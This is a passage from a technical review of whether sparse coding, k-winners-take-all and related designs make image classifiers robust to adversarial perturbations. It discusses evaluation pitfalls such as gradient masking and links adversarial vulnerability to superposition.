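The last step is quantisation. If the magnitude of a surviving inner product exceeds a threshold, the encoder replaces the inner product with a fixed value of the same sign. Otherwise, it outputs zero. An L-infinity perturbation of size ε can change the inner product with an atom d by at most ε‖d‖₁, and the threshold is three times that maximum.

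An atom whose 48 entries all have size 0.144 has an L1 norm of 6.93. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of ε = 8/255, or 8 of the 255 brightness levels, an attack can change its inner product by at most 0.22. An inner product of 1.0 will therefore stay above the threshold of 0.65, and the encoder's output for it won't change as long as it stays in the top 50. An inner product of 0.4 can't reach the threshold. The attack can push inner products between about 0.43 and 0.87 across the threshold, switching a unit on or off, but it can never flip a unit's sign.

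A small convolutional network, the decoder, turns the quantised codes back into an array the size of the original image, and a standard classifier labels the result. Bakiskan and colleagues trained the decoder and classifier together to label images correctly, so the decoder's output doesn't have to look like the original. The system averages the classifier's confidences over ten random runs of the encoder.

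### Accuracy beside adversarial training

They compared the front end with adversarial training on the same classifier architecture. Standard adversarial training uses examples from PGD, a faster version uses one-step attacks, and a variant called TRADES changes the loss to balance clean and attacked accuracy. The second dataset, Imagenette, is a ten-class subset of ImageNet photographs, cropped to 160 × 160 pixels. The table gives accuracy in percent. Attacked accuracy is measured at ε = 8/255 under the strongest attack tried on each system.

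| | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.10 | 0.00 | 89.35 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 79.41 | 42.05 | 80.97 | 53.32 |
| Adversarial training (one-step) | 80.86 | 42.42 | – | – |
| TRADES | 75.17 | 45.79 | 80.08 | 59.46 |
| Sparse front end | 80.06 | 39.53 | 79.36 | 65.45 |

The front end performed nearly as well as adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and better on Imagenette, without being trained on adversarial examples. Bakiskan and colleagues suggest that Imagenette's small training set of 9,469 images may have limited how well adversarial training worked.

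These benchmarks are now out of date. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same ε under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks. They used adversarial training with much larger networks and a large supply of generated images. The best figure in 2026 should be at least as high. No sparse front end discussed here has come near that accuracy, though none has had comparable resources.

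The figure of 39.53 per cent came from a transferred attack. Bakiskan and colleagues first ran a white-box attack, which replaced the quantiser with a smooth approximation to get usable gradients and averaged over the encoder's randomness. It left accuracy at 61.28 per cent. They then built a substitute with the same dictionary but a decoder trained to reconstruct the image, computed perturbations on it, and applied them to the real system. The most effective version treated the encoder and decoder as if they passed the image through unchanged. Since the transferred attack reduced accuracy further, the white-box attack had missed many adversarial examples.

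Their tests with parts of the encoder removed show where it went wrong. They retrained the decoder and classifier each time, and also tried two simpler designs.

| | Clean | White-box attack | Transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete front end | 80.06 | 61.28 | 39.53 |
| Without quantisation | 81.68 | 38.48 | 37.95 |
| Without random discarding | 76.93 | 76.61 | 34.68 |
| Without selecting the top 50 | 65.72 | 23.35 | 29.95 |
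| Sparse autoencoder keeping 50 of 500 channels | 91.33 | 0.06 | 71.88 |
| Blurring the image | 91.59 | 0.00 | 72.80 |

Quantisation adds less than 2 points of accuracy under whichever attack is stronger. It seems to add 23 under the white-box attack, but most of that apparent benefit was gradient masking. Without random discarding, the white-box attack barely lowered accuracy, while the transferred attack more than halved it. Selecting the strongest coefficients made the largest real difference, about 16 points, though it isn't enough alone, since the sparse autoencoder had no robustness. Bakiskan and colleagues conclude that the protection comes from combining the steps. They may be right, but a better attack could still lower the figure of 39.53.

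A later version leaves out the random step and keeps 15 coefficients per patch, which makes it easier to attack properly. *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2021) reports 85.45 per cent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, 6 points better than standard adversarial training, and 37.33 per cent under a white-box attack at ε = 8/255. A weaker form of the attack, with 10 random starting points per image, left accuracy at 46.89 per cent. Using 100 starting points lowered it to 38.43 per cent, and letting gradients flow through the 30 largest coefficients instead of 15 lowered it to 37.33.

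This version also did better than standard adversarial training under other norms. Its accuracy was 60.47 per cent against L2 perturbations of size 0.6, compared with 52.09 for adversarial training, and 47.13 per cent against L1 perturbations of size 30, compared with 19.98. Bakiskan and colleagues explain that any attack has to switch entries of the code on or off to work. This is an attraction of the design, but the competing networks had trained only on L-infinity perturbations, so training them on L2 or L1 perturbations would have made the comparison fairer.

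The black-box results are harder to interpret. An attack that uses only the final label needed perturbations with an average L2 norm of 3.04 to fool the front end and 0.88 to fool the adversarially trained network. A second attack of the same type needed 3.43 and 2.08. The two averages for the adversarially trained network differ by more than a factor of two, so the attacks' distances are loose upper limits on the smallest perturbation that would work.

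### Why transferred examples are weak evidence

Some of the most striking claims for sparse coding come from experiments that used only transferred examples. *Classifiers Based on Deep Sparse Coding Architectures are Robust to Deep Learning Transferable Examples* (Springer, Strauss and colleagues, 2018) tested a model with several sparse coding layers, in which the higher layers also send feedback to the lower ones. The model learned from photographs of faces paired with images of the people's names. A linear classifier then used the top layer's 512 units to predict whether a face belonged to the actor Halle Berry.

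Springer and colleagues used DenseNet121, a convolutional network, to compute adversarial perturbations for 150 held-out faces, half of them Berry's. They showed the perturbed faces to four other convolutional networks and to the sparse coding model. Those four networks became much less accurate, while the sparse coding model did about as well as before.

The convolutional networks had much in common with the network that produced the attack. All five had been trained on ImageNet before Springer and colleagues adapted them to faces, and the sparse coding model had not. It also seems to have ignored much of the fine detail that the others relied on, since removing that detail with a low-pass filter hurt only the convolutional networks. A perturbation made largely of fine detail would therefore have had little effect on the sparse coding model, whether or not its code was sparse.

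Testing a defence only with a transferred attack can be misleading. In Bakiskan and colleagues' results, a classifier given blurred images was 72.80 per cent accurate under their transferred attack and 0.00 per cent accurate under a white-box one. Judged by the transferred attack alone, blurring would have seemed a better defence than adversarial training.

As a second piece of evidence, Springer and colleagues report that the top layer of the sparse model barely changed when they perturbed the image. The average change was 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.44 to 0.68 in three of the convolutional networks. But it was only 0.08 in the fourth, InceptionV3, which still lost accuracy. A small average change can reduce accuracy if it lies in a direction that the classifier uses.

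They did not run a direct gradient attack because the model's gradient was difficult to obtain. When they estimated the gradient by changing one pixel at a time, the resulting perturbations fooled the model. Their experiment therefore supports a narrower claim, that an attacker without access to a sparse coding model may not be able to fool it with perturbations computed on ordinary networks. The attacker might still succeed by building a substitute sparse coding model and computing the perturbations on that.

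### Convolutional sparse coding as a trained layer

A sparse coding layer can also replace a layer of the classifier. In *Revisiting Sparse Convolutional Model for Visual Recognition*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2022) replaced the first convolutional layer of ResNet-18 with one that outputs a sparse code. The layer minimises the same kind of objective as E, with a dictionary of small patterns that can appear anywhere in the image. They learned the dictionary from labels, along with the rest of the network, by passing gradients back through the steps of the minimisation.

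The network was about as accurate as the ordinary ResNet-18, scoring 95.20 per cent against 95.54 on CIFAR-10 and 69.47 per cent against 68.98 on ImageNet. It trained at nearly the same speed, partly because the layer takes only two steps of a fast version of ISTA. Two steps are unlikely to reach the minimum when atoms overlap. About 48 per cent of the layer's outputs on CIFAR-10 were non-zero, which makes the code much denser than the codes the certificates work best for.

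The layer has an unusual advantage in that its sparsity weight λ can be changed after training. With a larger λ, the code can leave more of the input unexplained, which is useful if part of the input is noise. Dai and colleagues trained with λ = 0.1, then estimated a better value for noisy test images from the size of the unexplained part, or residual. To learn how the residual relates to the best λ, they added noise of the same type to the training images. The method therefore requires knowing the type of noise, but not its strength.

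On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, averaged over five strengths, the ordinary network was 44.43 per cent accurate and the sparse coding network 50.58 per cent. Adjusting λ raised the sparse coding network's accuracy to 64.92 per cent. At the strongest noise level, setting λ to 0.94 raised it from 27.92 to 48.84 per cent. The gain was smaller for impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. There, accuracy rose from 54.13 to 57.48 per cent.

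The results for adversarial perturbations look similar, but they mean something different.

| | L-infinity, ε = 8/255 | L2, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.01 | 29.47 |
| Sparse coding layer, λ = 0.1 | 0.11 | 29.95 |
| Sparse coding layer, λ tuned afterwards | 35.18 | 62.80 |

Dai and colleagues computed the perturbations against the network with λ = 0.1, then changed λ and classified the same perturbed images again. The last row is therefore the result of a transferred attack between two closely related networks. An attacker who knew or guessed the new λ would compute new perturbations for it. The middle row is the white-box result, where the sparse coding layer made almost no difference.

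There is also reason to doubt the L2 results. An ordinary ResNet-18 kept 29.47 per cent accuracy, which suggests that the L2 attack was weak. An undefended network usually has almost no accuracy left at this budget, and one tested by Bakiskan and colleagues fell to 0.00 per cent at a norm of 0.6.

It is also unclear how a defender would choose λ in practice. A defender can detect strong random noise from the residual, but an adversarial perturbation can be small enough to barely change it. Using a high λ for every image would avoid the need to choose, but it would lower accuracy on clean images, and the adversarial experiment's results don't include the size of that drop.

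### LCANets

The LCA provides more thorough competition than two steps of ISTA. In *LCANets*, Teti and colleagues used an LCA layer as the first stage of ResNet classifiers and tested them on images and on video clips of human actions. They also ran what they describe as the first attacks with full knowledge of a sparse coding layer in a convolutional network. Teti points out that in many earlier tests of sparse front ends, the attacker computed perturbations on a standard network and knew little or nothing about the sparse code.

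LCANets were about as accurate as standard networks on clean inputs and significantly more accurate on corrupted images, including a version of CIFAR-10 with added noise and other distortions. They also did well on UCF-101, a set of action videos, against a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs for many queries. Under this attack, they were competitive with an adversarially trained network and with a VOneNet, whose first stage is a fixed model of V1.

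The network was much less robust to a white-box PGD attack on the same videos. Teti and colleagues conclude that sparse coding layers are "not very robust" to such attacks, contrary to earlier hypotheses. The black-box attack had evidently missed perturbations that existed. This is the clearest negative result for sparse coding as a defence on its own, and it comes from researchers who had designed the network hoping it would be robust.

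Kasenbacher, Ehret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP-LCA*, cite LCANets as evidence of state-of-the-art robustness to both corruptions and adversarial attacks, without mentioning the white-box result. To speed up the LCA, which typically needs hundreds of steps, they trained a convolutional network to predict the units' final states and started the LCA from that prediction instead of from zero. They report that it then converges orders of magnitude faster and finds better codes.

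The speed would help with testing, because thorough attacks would take less time to run. But the predictor may also create a new weakness. Kasenbacher and colleagues use a hard threshold, which gives the objective many local minima, and the starting point influences which one the LCA reaches. An attacker might therefore steer the LCA towards a different code by fooling the predictor, which is an ordinary feedforward network. Their experiments concentrate on noise and denoising, so this is only a possibility.

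*LCANets++* (2023), by Dibbo, Teti and colleagues, applied the approach to audio and used lateral competition in several layers instead of one. The networks classified speech commands and other sounds, and were more robust to noise and attacks than LCANets and standard networks. The attacks included the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step and is much weaker than a long PGD search. It would be useful to test whether competition in later layers also helps image classifiers resist the attack that defeated LCANets.

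### Why larger perturbations may not be large enough

Paiton and colleagues needed larger perturbations to fool their LCA networks than to fool ordinary ones, yet LCANets failed against PGD. These findings are compatible because only the PGD attack limited the size of the perturbation. A network can require perturbations several times larger than an ordinary network does and still misclassify nearly every image within the usual limit.

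In CIFAR-10 experiments by Bakiskan and colleagues, one black-box attack fooled an undefended classifier with perturbations that had an average L2 norm of 0.11. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.74, about 16 times as much. The comparison is rough, since an L-infinity attacker can't choose every direction freely. But if a sparse coding layer tripled the distance to 0.33, PGD at ε = 8/255 would probably still succeed on almost every image.

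The networks were different too. The LCA's advantage had already shrunk on photographs and with Paiton and colleagues' two-layer classifiers, and Teti and colleagues put the LCA in front of ResNets with up to 50 layers. Later layers can amplify whatever part of a perturbation passes through the first layer. One response would be to control how the patterns overlap throughout the network. In *Architectural Adversarial Robustness*, Murdock and Lucey treat the weights of all layers as one large structured matrix and measure its coherence.

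Luther and Seung's results on MNIST digits also fit the contrast between corrupted images and white-box attacks. Random noise changed the sparse code much less than a worst-case perturbation of the same size could. Good performance on noisy images is therefore poor evidence of adversarial robustness.

Teti and colleagues found that sparse coding did help adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, adding an LCA front end significantly improved their accuracy on both corrupted and attacked images. This may be because many images lie near the limit of what an attacker can reach in such networks. Bakiskan and colleagues' two label-only attacks needed perturbations with average norms of 0.88 and 2.08 to fool an adversarially trained network, close to the 1.74 that the usual budget allows. Even a modest increase in the required perturbation could then protect many images, whereas it would protect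 almost none in an undefended network.

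## Keeping only the strongest activations

The simplest way to make a layer's code sparse is k-winners-take-all, which keeps the k largest activations and zeroes the rest. Some sparse autoencoders use this rule. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2020) proposed it as a defence for image classifiers in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*. It replaces the usual rectifier (ReLU), which zeroes only negative activations. They apply the rule across a whole layer and keep a fixed fraction of its units, usually a tenth or a fifth.

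### How a change of winner makes the output jump

Suppose a layer has five units and k is 2. The next layer computes a score equal to 0.4 times unit 1, plus unit 2, minus unit 3. The classifier outputs "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image: activations | 0.90 | 0.520 | 0.500 | 0.20 | −0.30 | |
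| Original image: output | 0.90 | 0.520 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.880 |
| Perturbed image: activations | 0.90 | 0.505 | 0.515 | 0.20 | −0.30 | |
| Perturbed image: output | 0.90 | 0 | 0.515 | 0 | 0 | −0.155 |

No activation moves by more than 0.015, but unit 3 overtakes unit 2 and the answer changes to "dog". With a rectifier and the same weights, units 2 and 3 would both stay on, the score would fall from 0.38 to 0.35, and the answer would still be "cat".

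Nearly all of the fall happens at the swap, when units 2 and 3 are both at 0.51. Xiao and colleagues show that the jump equals this shared value times the difference between the two units' outgoing weights, here 0.51 × (−1 − 1) = −1.02. A smaller k makes the jump larger, because the units that swap then have larger values. The L1 code of an LCA has no such jumps.

### The argument from dense discontinuities

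The gradient at the original image does not reflect the jump. The score's slope is 0.4 for unit 1, 1 for unit 2 and 0 for unit 3. If those slopes held everywhere, making the score negative would require changing the activations by 0.82 in L2 norm, but a change of just over 0.014 is enough.

An attacker could easily find a single swap like this one by chance. Xiao and colleagues argue that a real network has so many of them that gradient search fails. They prove that as a layer with random weights gets wider, a smaller change to the image is enough to make a different set of winners almost certain. The exception is brightening or dimming the whole image, which doesn't affect the ranking. New winners in an early layer can change the winners in all the later ones, so a PGD step tends to end at a point where the gradient it followed no longer applies. The theorem covers only untrained weights,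 but the scores of their trained network also changed erratically under attack.

The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that ResNet-18 classifiers labelled correctly. Attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.031, or about 8/255, and the accuracy under attack is for the most successful of several attacks. The k-winners networks kept only the strongest tenth of their activations.

| Training | Rectifier, clean | Rectifier, attacked | k-winners, clean | k-winners, attacked |
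|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.9 | 0.0 | 89.3 | 13.1 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.5 | 43.6 | 78.9 | 50.7 |
| TRADES | 79.7 | 49.8 | 76.6 | 55.0 |

### Gradient masking

Xiao and colleagues wanted a network whose adversarial examples are "evasive rather than eliminated", meaning that they still exist but are hard to find. Whether an adversarial example exists depends only on the labels the network assigns to the images the attacker is allowed to use, not on the network's gradients. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that gradient masking can make gradient-based attacks fail without reducing the number of adversarial perturbations.

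Tramèr and colleagues give an extreme case in which an undefended network's final scores are rounded very finely. The rounding hardly ever changes the labels, so nearly all the adversarial examples still work, but the gradient is now zero or undefined everywhere and PGD cannot use it to find them. An attacker could still estimate the slope by comparing the scores of images a little further apart.

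Discontinuities may even create adversarial examples. The perturbed image in the five-unit example fools the k-winners layer but would not fool a rectified layer with the same weights. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that this could happen in the real networks too.

### Breaking k-winners-take-all

They first ran PGD on the released networks for 400 steps, compared with 20 to 40 in the original tests. The loss fluctuated strongly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. When they plotted the loss around clean images, they saw short plateaus separated by sudden jumps, even though the input changed by no more than 0.1 per cent. The gradient describes the slope of one plateau but not the trend across many.

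They solved this by averaging over the plateaus. At each step they created 20,000 noisy copies of the current image, computed the gradient at each copy, and moved the image along the average gradient. In the five-unit example, suppose the noise shifts each activation independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. Unit 2 then exceeds unit 3 about 61 per cent of the time, so the average slope is about 0.61 for unit 2 and −0.39 for unit 3. From this, the attacker can tell that raising unit 3 lowers the score.

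After 100 of these steps, accuracy was 0 per cent for the network with standard training and 0.16 per cent for the adversarially trained one. An ordinary adversarially trained network had kept 43.6 per cent accuracy in the original tests. So k-winners-take-all gave no protection itself and removed nearly all the protection that adversarial training normally gives. Adversarial training probably failed because it needs an attack that reliably finds adversarial examples for the network to learn from, and PGD could not find them in these networks.

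This attack computes two million gradients per image, and a version with far fewer would have made the defence look more robust than it probably is. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) tested k-winners-take-all with a similar method in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, but averaged over only 16 nearby points. Their attack still left accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 30.7 per cent, compared with 48.2 per cent under ordinary PGD. They trained their own network, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

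Attackers can also succeed without the network's gradients. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) labelled training images by querying the defended network, trained a substitute on those labels, and used perturbations made on the substitute to attack the defended network. Under this attack, k-winners-take-all did about as well as no defence, or slightly worse. Xiao and colleagues had found that their network kept 62.6 per cent accuracy under a transferred attack, against 18.9 per cent for the ordinary network. But their substitute was an ordinary network of a different design that had not been trained to imitate the target.

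### The robust sparse Fourier transform

Bafna and colleagues published another of the thirteen defences in 2018. It applies a top-k rule to the image instead of to a hidden layer, and is meant for attackers who can change only a few pixels, but by any amount. The defence represents the image as a sum of wave patterns and, like the front end of Marzi and colleagues, rebuilds it from the k largest coefficients. A classifier trained on images rebuilt this way then labels the result.

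The defence's designers claimed more than 75 per cent accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change 55 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues thought this improbable, because changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a different digit. The original tests computed perturbations on a classifier without the defence, then checked whether the defence removed them. Tramèr and colleagues instead ran an existing attack through the transform and the classifier together, which took little work because every step already had a usable gradient. The median successful attack changed 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network.

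### Choosing winners at random

Local winner-take-all networks divide each layer into small blocks and keep one active unit per block. In *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*, Panousis, Chatzis and colleagues (2021) chose the winner at random, giving units with higher activations a better chance. If units 2 and 3 of the earlier example formed a block, unit 2 would win 50.5 per cent of the time on the original image and 49.8 per cent on the perturbed one. The average output therefore changes smoothly, and an attacker who averages over enough random draws can follow its gradient.

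Their best networks had two units per block, so half the units were active, which is not very sparse. Randomness also seems to have mattered more than sparseness. On MNIST, one of their rectified networks kept 8.2 per cent accuracy under PGD. A version in which the stronger unit always won kept 30.2 per cent, and the random version, with the same number of active units, kept 90.0. Panousis and colleagues saw that the scores barely changed during an attack and concluded that the attacker was "completely obstructed from successfully exploiting gradient information". They took this as a sign of robustness, but the description also fits gradient masking. They had copied their test procedure from an earlier defence based on error-correcting codes. Tramèr and colleagues cut that defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a reported 57 per cent to under 5.

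A follow-up, *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness* (Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis, 2021), added adversarial training. It reports 92.26 per cent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 82.60 per cent under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. When the attack averaged its gradients over 20 draws, accuracy was still 79.00 per cent. Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74 per cent three years later, with far more resources.

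These networks seem not to have been independently tested, and there are good reasons to doubt the figures. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack and describes it as suitable for randomised defences. But *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found it less effective than other attacks against defences that transform the image at random. AutoAttack looks for perturbations that fool the network once, whereas an attacker needs ones that fool it on most random draws. When Eustratiadis and colleagues attacked four other networks with random components, averaging over nearby images as well as random draws lowered the networks' accuracy by a further 5 to 18 points.

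Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) recommend avoiding randomness where possible. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* presents evidence that making a defence deterministic makes it easier to test without weakening a truly robust one. By that standard, the drop from 90.0 to 30.2 per cent on MNIST without random winners is a bad sign. Randomness also helps an attacker who can keep trying. An input that fools the network on 5 per cent of draws has a 64 per cent chance of fooling it at least once in 20 attempts.

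### Random noise and chosen perturbations

There is better evidence that sparse layers tolerate random noise. Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019), in *How Can We Be So Dense?*, trained networks that combine k-winners layers with sparse weights. They tested them on MNIST digits with up to half the pixels turned nearly white, at 11 noise levels including zero. With two convolutional layers, accuracy averaged over the levels was 94 per cent for a sparse network and 88 per cent for a dense one. With one convolutional layer, the figures were 91 and 68 per cent. Sparse networks also did better on spoken words mixed with white noise. Ahmad and Scheinkman did not test the networks against adversarial attacks.

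Their explanation rests on counting the patterns that activate a unit. Suppose a unit responds when at least two of its four preferred inputs are active, and a random pattern activates four inputs. With 100 inputs, the pattern activates the unit 0.7 per cent of the time. With 1,000 inputs, this falls to 0.007 per cent. Large sparse codes therefore rarely confuse a random pattern with a stored one. However, about 3 million of the 41 billion possible patterns still activate the unit, and an attacker needs only one of them.

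The same difference arises with small changes to an image. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, is 0.5 from a flat boundary between two classes. Random noise with an L2 norm of 10 changes each value by about 0.18, or 46 brightness levels, which is very visible. But it typically moves the image only 10/√3072 = 0.18 towards or away from the boundary, and pushes it across about 0.3 per cent of the time. An attacker who knows the direction of the boundary needs a norm of just over 0.5, or about 2 brightness levels per value. A network can therefore withstand heavy random noise and still fail under a perturbation one-twentieth as large.

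Noise tolerance is still useful because randomised smoothing turns it into a guarantee against adversarial perturbations, though only those much smaller than the noise. Sparse codes can also resist noise better than attacks, as in Luther and Seung's experiment and in LCANets.

Evidence on sparse weights has the same limitation. In Ahmad and Scheinkman's tests, a network whose hidden layer had sparse weights but dense activity did worst under noise, at 64 per cent, while one with dense weights and sparse activity reached 91 per cent. *The State of Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that agents with sparse weights coped better on average with strong random noise in their observations, but that weight sparsity made little difference when the noise was weak. Smaller networks were also generally more robust to strong noise, so the number of weights may matter as much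 as their sparseness.

### Checks for a defence based on sparsity

An attack on a sparse defence should target the whole system, including the step that makes the code sparse. If that step is discontinuous, the attacker should average gradients over enough nearby images that adding more makes no difference. If the step is random, the attacker should also average over the random draws or hold them fixed.

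Evaluators should then try attacks that use only the network's outputs, and check that none succeeds more often than the gradient-based attack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) applies this check to a randomised oscillatory network, which kept 81.81 per cent accuracy under a gradient-free attack and 76.63 per cent under AutoAttack. The network passed, but this is weak reassurance because k-winners-take-all also passed in tests by Eustratiadis and colleagues, with 70.2 per cent accuracy under a gradient-free attack and 48.2 per cent under PGD. The 2026 paper acknowledges that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the accuracy it reports.

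An attack's success rate should rise with the size of the perturbation until the attack always works. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker can change each by 0.5, the attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey. No classifier can then do better than chance, which is 10 per cent for ten equally common classes. The defence based on error-correcting codes had a reported accuracy of nearly 40 per cent at that size, which showed Tramèr and colleagues that the attack was failing.

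Robustness comparisons also need networks with equal clean accuracy, because a network can often gain robustness by losing accuracy on clean images. With adversarial training, k-winners-take-all appeared to be 7.1 points more robust than the rectified network, but it was 4.6 points less accurate on clean images. Even before anyone ran a stronger attack, the rectified network trained with TRADES was only 0.9 points less robust than the k-winners network, at about the same clean accuracy (79.7 against 78.9 per cent).

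Evaluators can also test the attack itself. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes how to modify a defended network so that every test image has an adversarial example within the budget. An attack that can't find these examples is too weak to support a claim of robustness. The original evaluations of eleven of thirteen published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven, and stronger attacks broke the remaining two.

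## How packing many sparse features into few dimensions creates vulnerability

Models of V1 represent an image with more units than the image has dimensions. Many interpretability researchers believe that ordinary neural networks do the reverse and pack many sparse features into a layer with fewer dimensions, which they call superposition. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is in French", that the network represents as a direction in its activation space. In superposition, there are more features than dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles to each other, and an attacker may be able to exploit the overlaps.

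The sparse coding equation, x = Da, also applies here, with the layer's activations replacing the image and the feature directions replacing the atoms. A sparse coding model infers the long code a from the short vector x, whereas a network in superposition keeps only the short vector, and later layers read each feature from it with an inner product, as in a single feedforward pass. With the three directions from the earlier example, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), activating only the third feature at 1 gives read-outs of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The first two are interference, and no competition between units removes them. The robustness arguments based on competition and the encoder gap therefore don't apply to such a layer.

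### Why sparse features can share dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks learn superposition when their features are sparse. The networks compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions, read each value back with an inner product, and pass the result through a rectifier.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can give the features opposite directions, +1 and −1, so that the single activation is x₁ − x₂. If only the first feature is active, the activation is positive, and the rectifier returns x₁ for the first feature and zero for the second. The scheme fails only when both are active. If each is independently active for 5 per cent of inputs, both are active for 0.25 per cent. A network that dropped one feature would be wrong for 5 per cent of inputs, which is 20 times as often.

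When all five features were always active, the networks with two dimensions kept the two most important features and dropped the rest. When five equally important features were each active 5 per cent of the time, the network kept all of them and arranged their directions in a regular pentagon. A purely linear network never gains from superposition, because it has no rectifier to remove the interference.

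### The cost for a linear read-out

Suppose a layer holds n features in d dimensions. Feature j has the value xⱼ and a direction vⱼ of length one, so the activations are h = Σⱼ xⱼvⱼ. The read-out of feature i is

vᵢ · h = Σⱼ (vᵢ · vⱼ) xⱼ

An attacker who adds δⱼ to each xⱼ changes this read-out by Σⱼ (vᵢ · vⱼ) δⱼ. If the perturbation has an L2 norm of ε, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the change to

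ε √(Σⱼ (vᵢ · vⱼ)²)

The attacker reaches this limit by making each δⱼ proportional to the overlap vᵢ · vⱼ. If vᵢ overlaps with no other vⱼ, the sum under the root is 1 and the read-out moves by at most ε.

When features overlap, the sum equals vᵢᵀ(VVᵀ)vᵢ, where V is the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. If the directions are spread evenly, VVᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix. Its d diagonal entries add up to n because each direction has length one, so each entry is n/d, and vᵢᵀ(VVᵀ)vᵢ is also n/d. The most damaging perturbation therefore moves the read-out √(n/d) times as far as it would without overlap. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the factor is √5, or about 2.24.

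No other arrangement is better on average, since the mean of the squared factor over all features is at least n/d. Coherence would be a poor guide here because it measures only the largest overlap, whereas the factor depends on all of them. For directions of length one, 1 divided by the squared factor is what Elhage and colleagues call a feature's dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself. In this arrangement, each of the 100 features has a fifth of a dimension.

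With a budget of 0.1, the best attack changes the target feature by 0.045 and each of the other 99 by about 0.009. The read-out moves by 0.224, of which 0.179 is interference from the other features, which may have nothing to do with the target. If the attacker can instead change every feature by up to ε (an L-infinity limit), the read-out can move by ε times the sum of the absolute overlaps, and that sum could be as large as 21 here.

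These factors apply when the attacker can adjust the features separately before the layer compresses them. If the attacker perturbs the activations h directly, no read-out changes by more than the L2 norm of the perturbation, however many features overlap, because each direction has length one. An attacker who controls an image's pixels has some indirect control over the features, but how much depends on the earlier layers.

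### What thresholds change

A rectifier with a negative bias returns zero until the read-out exceeds a threshold. In the example with 100 features, overlaps are typically about 0.2 in size, so one other feature active at 1 shifts an inactive feature's read-out by about 0.2. A threshold of 0.3 removes that interference.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that networks learn such biases to suppress the interference that natural inputs cause, and that an attacker can overwhelm them by coordinating many features. In the example, an attacker activates the feature by raising its read-out from 0 to 0.3. This takes a perturbation of 0.134, compared with 0.3 if the features didn't overlap. If natural interference has already raised the read-out to 0.2, a perturbation of 0.045 is enough.

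The threshold therefore protects inactive features until the perturbation is large enough to activate them. Once a feature is active, its output changes at the full rate, up to 2.24 times the size of the perturbation. Gorton and Lewis write that an adversary can make the total interference arbitrarily large, but for one layer and a fixed L2 budget it can't exceed the limit above. They also suggest that errors compound, because spurious features in one layer become inputs to the next. That could produce much larger effects in a deep network, though the thresholds in each layer would remove some of the errors.

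### Superposition and robustness in toy models

Elhage and colleagues also proposed that superposition makes networks vulnerable. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, they attacked toy networks trained on features of different sparsity and found that vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since other convincing explanations exist. But they pointed out that if they are right, a network would have to represent fewer features to become robust.

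Gorton and Lewis tested this with networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units. They trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was active between 10 and 100 per cent of the time. Sparser features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to perturbations of 10 per cent of the average input size. However, vulnerability dipped where features formed opposite pairs.

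Changing the sparsity also changes the data, so this experiment alone can't isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that this bias works against their result, because when fewer features are active, more rectifiers output zero and the attack has fewer paths through the network. Their second experiment is more convincing because it compared networks at the same sparsity. They trained new networks on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. These networks were less vulnerable than the ordinary ones and represented fewer features per dimension. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

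Part of this effect is unsurprising, because once a network stops representing a feature, its output for that feature no longer depends on the input, so an attacker can't change it. But some of the trained networks were more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the pattern of overlaps matters as well as the total, and the dip for opposite pairs also suggests this. Their main attack added a little noise to get around inactive rectifiers, which have zero gradient, and then took a single gradient step. A longer search might find more damaging perturbations, especially for the networks trained against the single-step attack.

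### Sparse autoencoder loss as a measure of superposition

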